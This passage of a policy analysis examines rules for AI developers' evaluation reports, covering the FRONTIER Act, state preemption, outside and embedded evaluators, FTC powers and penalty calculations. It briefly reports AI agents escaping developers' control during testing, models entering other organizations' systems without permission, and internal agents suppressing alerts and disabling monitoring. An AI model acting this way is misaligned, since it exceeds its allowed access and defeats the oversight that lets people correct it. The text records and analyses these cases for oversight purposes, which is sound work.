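However, the draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of these reports. That would have been a much clearer basis for the five items than New York's power to "consider" additional requirements. The department could also have made rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing risk, which might have allowed it to require a common number of attempts. But the rulemaking power and the reporting duty would have expired after three years, so a slow agency might have finished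 its rule shortly before both lapsed.

A separate section directed NIST to create a template for documenting models. Trahan's summary of the draft mentions fields such as the model's name, release date and training data cutoff. These fields are useful, but they don't cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Its transparency report has much the same contents as the June draft's. As in the draft, the maximum penalty is $1 million per day of violation, and the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who opts in, can ask a court to order compliance. Two new provisions would make reports easier to check. Developers must provide the report's summaries in a machine-readable format, and a developer that redacts a report must send the full version to a new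 Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

These provisions would help enforce a precisely defined reporting item, but the bill doesn't contain one. For example, software could download every developer's summary, but the summaries might not include the number of attempts.

The agency's power over reports is also narrower than it was in June. The Under Secretary could still set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for them, but the words "minimum quality" have been removed. A table with a column for attempts is arguably a format. A developer would answer that a format determines how to present information, not which information to provide. The developer could also cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

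A different section of the bill provides the stronger legal basis. It requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements could include a promise to report the five items for every test. Large developers would have to follow their frameworks and hire an auditor each year to check that they had. New York and Illinois could create this combination only by working together.

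The new office may struggle to do this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, mainly objects that the bill does very little to establish the office. The office must write three sets of rules in 180 days, so it could easily put off evaluation reports.

### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its definition of risk transparency includes "the results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests for catastrophic risk, which closely matches the five sample items.

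The word "new" is ambiguous. The clause could block only duties added later, leaving existing ones such as California's four summaries in force. But the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which suggests they wanted to override existing laws too. On either reading, a New York rule adopted after the bill became law would be at risk of preemption. Preemption could therefore leave the vague state duties in place and prevent the states from making them more exact.

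The June draft's override would have ended after three years, but section 9 has no expiry date. Under section 9, states could still enforce general laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI. They could also set conditions for their own purchases of AI, so a state could ask for the five items in a contract even if it could no longer require them by statute.

### The November proposal

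Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed turning the override into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan hasn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

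A federal floor, which would let states set more protective rules, would work well when a state requires additional reporting items. If federal law required a summary of results and New York also required the number of attempts, New York's rule would be more protective on any sensible reading. A floor would be harder to apply when a state requires a different measure. If federal law required the score from a single attempt and a state required the best score from ten, neither rule would obviously protect people more. The bill should say who decides which rule is more protective, because otherwise the courts will have to decide.

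### Other federal proposals

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). It is less clear what evaluation reporting the draft would require in their place, or whether an agency could add to those requirements.

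In its own legislative framework, published the same week, the White House opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI and favored existing regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). An existing agency could still write reporting rules, but the White House would probably resist giving it broad power to do so.

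Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal would require large developers to publish a system card summarizing their tests, results and safeguards. California later adopted a similar requirement. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards for evaluations, so its proposal would probably leave the details to developers.

| Measure | Evaluation reporting | Could an agency set items? | Effect on state reporting rules |
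|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | None | Doubtful | None without a court ruling or new federal law |
| June draft | Information on risk assessments and results | Probably, through "minimum quality" rules | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Similar, and machine-readable | Perhaps for reports; more likely through frameworks | Blocks new duties and perhaps existing ones |
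| November proposal | Full text not released | Unclear | Keeps more protective rules |
| Blackburn's draft | Unclear | Unclear | Overrides catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers |

None of these is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will lack the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass.

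### One national rule or many state rules?

Supporters of a national rule mostly talk about cost. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

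Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) adds that large companies can afford lawyers to help them comply with many different state laws, while startups can't. This may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a poor argument against the state frontier laws. Their main reporting duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and their requirements are nearly identical from state to state.

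Comparability is a better argument for a national rule. States could require different tables, or different units for the same score. A single federal table would let readers compare every developer and would spare companies from calculating the same result in different ways.

Supporters of state rules reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. They also doubt that it could keep a law up to date. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Preemption has opponents in both parties. Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) signed a letter against the June draft. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

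States can also try out different tables before Congress chooses one. New York could discover within a year that developers were writing "not done" beside every human score, and change the rule. Congress could take much longer to correct the same mistake.

For evaluation reports, one national rule would be better than several state rules only if it listed the facts or told an agency to list them. A federal law that required another set of summaries and blocked New York from going further would be worse than no federal law. A floor with a common format would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Congress could achieve this by amending the FRONTIER Act's clause on "the results of each such assessment" to require the same fields for each test as the draft New York rule, and adding something like:

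> The Under Secretary shall set a common format and units by regulation and review them every year. A State may require additional facts in the same format.

The First Amendment applies to Congress too, so a developer could challenge the amended clause as it could challenge a state rule. The clause should be easier to defend than a duty to assess catastrophic risk, for the same reasons that apply to state rules.

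## How to check a filed report and make omission costly

A reporting rule deters omissions only if somebody is likely to notice them and the consequences outweigh what the developer gains by omitting something. A developer can leave out a required item, state it falsely, or state it truthfully in a way that misleads readers, and some of these faults are much easier to notice than others.

### Three faults and the evidence for each

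In the earlier example, a developer's model scored 89% with ten attempts per question but 20% with one. Suppose the test was on virology and a rule required the developer to report the number of attempts.

| Fault | Example | Who could notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item left out | The field for attempts is blank | Any reader | The report and the list of required items |
| Whole test left out | The virology test is missing from the report | An employee, auditor or regulator | A full list of the tests the developer ran |
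| False statement | "One attempt per question" | An employee, auditor or regulator | The test logs, or a repeat of the test |
| Misleading statement | A chart sets the 89% beside a rival's single-attempt 20%, with the ten attempts in a footnote | A specialist | The report and the details of the rival's test |

Software could find a blank field on the day of release, but it could not detect a test that the report omits entirely. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack suggests how large such a gap could be. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These were incidents rather than evaluations, but the problem is the same, because if the allegation is true, a reader of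 OpenAI's public reports could not have known about the others.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its report omits. In July 2026, after using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, and that the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for an outside check by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might never have found the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing for that check.

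An error in a reported figure can be just as hard to see. METR (2026) found a small one in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

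Misleading statements are the hardest to prove because they are consistent with the test logs, so the checker has to show what readers would wrongly conclude from them. A required field for the single-attempt score would avoid this argument, because a developer that reported only the 89% would have left that field blank.

Employees are well placed to notice all of these faults. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to the blogger thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. But employees may hesitate to talk to outsiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Whether or not the firings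 were justified, the researchers' colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is METR's assessment of the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend.

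The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have discovered this from the published version, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

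METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied only on the internal report. The reviewers could judge Anthropic's reasoning and notice what the public version lacked, but they couldn't check the figures against test logs. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback without altering its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public can't know whether the company blocked other reviews.

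METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review draws on extensive nonpublic data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

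This time Anthropic redacted a lot. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own AI development. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but not for most of the five sample items.

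Under the agreement, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Any rule on outside checks should give reviewers the same right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

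In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised employee-like access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

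The details differ between assessors. The most specific terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's summary of that project, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
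| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that uses rewards | Records and model versions from that run | None announced beyond the general terms |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and tests for six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' inner workings | "Deep access", not defined further | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

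Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

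Apollo and Transluce secured the right to explain how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on problems that the public report has to leave out.

These first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None appears designed to check whether a virology score in a system card matches the test logs. An assessor already inside the company could add that check with little extra work, if OpenAI agreed.

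Time is a bigger constraint for open-ended investigations. After the Hugging Face hack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Comparing five fields with the logs of each test would be far quicker than searching for unknown misbehavior.

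### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the pilot, but it covers the computing costs and lends equipment and workspace. It must also approve each team member, which lets it screen for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could also use such a power to keep out its harshest critics.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a conflict of interest. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't final, and an evaluator that hopes for better access next time has a reason to be lenient now. Goodfire may have a closer commercial relationship with OpenAI. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

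Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of outside evaluators. If every evaluator used it, readers could compare the terms that different developers had granted, much as they could compare test conditions if every developer reported the five sample items. However, an evaluator could describe its working conditions fully and still publish a score without the number of attempts. A rule on outside checks should therefore require disclosure of both working conditions and test conditions.

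AEF-1 can reveal a conflict of interest but can't remove one. Illinois's compulsory audits have the same weakness, because the developer hires the auditor. It would be better for the state to charge every large developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself. New York already plans to charge large developers for its AI office, so it could use a similar fee to pay for checks.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

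The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and can demand documents that evaluators never see. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

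The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Since 1983, its policy has been that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer told customers that its model had one attempt per question and the logs showed ten, the FTC would have a good case, provided customers cared about the score.

A half-truth can also be deceptive. A security company might buy GPT-6 Astra because of its advertised 100% score on ExploitBench, so leaving the number of attempts out of the advertising could matter. OpenAI would point out that the system card gave the number.

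Complete silence is harder to challenge. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered the case of a manufacturer that had failed to warn farmers adequately that its tractors could spray hot fuel. The commission decided that this silence was not deceptive but was unfair, because people had suffered serious injuries they couldn't reasonably have avoided. Leaving the number of attempts out of a report rarely causes an injury that anyone could trace to the omission. The FTC therefore probably can't punish a developer for leaving out an item that no rule requires.

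The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally seeks an order and can fine the company for breaking it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order. Such orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. If the FTC found both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims deceptive, it could settle with them on the same terms and require both to report the five items. That would give readers comparable reports from two of the leading developers, though not from their competitors.

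### The expected penalty

A company that cares only about money will compare what it gains from an omission with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

"Detection" here has to mean that somebody notices the fault, the authorities act on it and a court upholds the fine. If the chances of these three steps are 30%, 50% and 70%, the chance of all three happening is only about 10%. Outsiders could easily find missing results for US clinical trials, but the FDA had fined nobody by July 2026.

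SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will total about $50 billion. The maximum fine would then be about $1.5 billion, or about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

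| Chance of detection | Expected SB 53 penalty | Equivalent revenue | Expected EU penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 5 seconds | $15 million | 2 hours |
| 10% | $100,000 | 47 seconds | $150 million | 19 hours |
| 50% | $500,000 | 4 minutes | $750 million | 4 days |
| 100% | $1 million | 8 minutes | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

Suppose Anthropic expected that reporting an alarming test result would cost it just 0.01% of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 million. A single SB 53 fine would be too small to deter it from omitting the result, even if it were certain to be caught. If a company stood to gain $10 million by omitting a result and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $100 million to outweigh the gain.

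The EU figures assume the maximum fine. The Commission would be very unlikely to impose that for one missing number, because it has to consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate. But even 1% of the maximum would be $15 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million, which is still more than California's maximum for one violation.

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine, but real offenders may respond more to the chance of being caught. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much stronger evidence that the chance of being caught deters crime than that harsher punishment does. That evidence is about crimes by individuals, so it may not apply to companies with large legal departments.

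### What the calculation leaves out

The total penalty depends on how many violations a court counts. If a report covered ten tests and left all five items blank for each, a court that counted every blank separately could fine the developer up to $50 million under SB 53. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, counting 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, would produce only $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

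An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than a fine. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If a fifth of that came from the EU, a week without sales there would cost it about $260 million. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but it would need a much stronger reason than a blank field in a report. It would be more likely to act if the developer refused to supply the missing facts and the Commission couldn't rule out a serious risk without them.

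Customers can penalize omissions without a regulator by signing contracts that make payment depend on a complete report. If a customer spends $100 million a year on a model, withholding one month's payment would hold back more than $8 million.

Reputation favors disclosing a bad result only when people are likely to discover the omission and care about it. A developer that reports the result may lose customers, but one that hides it may suffer if a journalist or former employee reveals it, especially while the company is trying to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is. A public table of fields left blank would make omissions easier to discover.

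Even a developer with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and Anthropic has warned that the FTC's inquiry could be expensive. A company that has resisted investigators may face higher costs. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

### Spot checks and daily fines

Regulators can raise the chance of detecting false figures without checking every one. Suppose a developer's report contains 50 figures and an inspector compares ten random figures with the test logs. If one figure in the report is false, the chance of finding it is 20%. If five are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%. Spot checks are better at catching repeated false reporting than a single false figure. Regulators should also check any figure that was decisive in the decision to release.

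The inspector needs some assurance that the logs are complete. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure didn't concern evaluation logs, but it shows why a company should store its test records where the model under test can't change them.

A rule could combine spot checks with a fine that grows with the company and the delay:

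> Each year the regulator shall choose at least ten figures at random from each large developer's reports and have an evaluator it selects compare them with the test logs. Developers shall share the cost through a common fee. The evaluator shall publish the result of each comparison and state whether the developer limited the evaluator's access. A developer that leaves a required field blank or false for more than 14 days after notice shall pay 0.01% of its previous year's revenue per field for each further day.

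For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the fine would be $5 million per field per day. For one just above the $500 million threshold, it would be about $50,000. The 14 days give an honest developer time to correct a mistake. But if the regulator can show that the developer knew a figure was false, it should be able to fine the developer from the date of publication. Otherwise a company could knowingly publish a false figure and avoid a fine by correcting it after an inspector found it.
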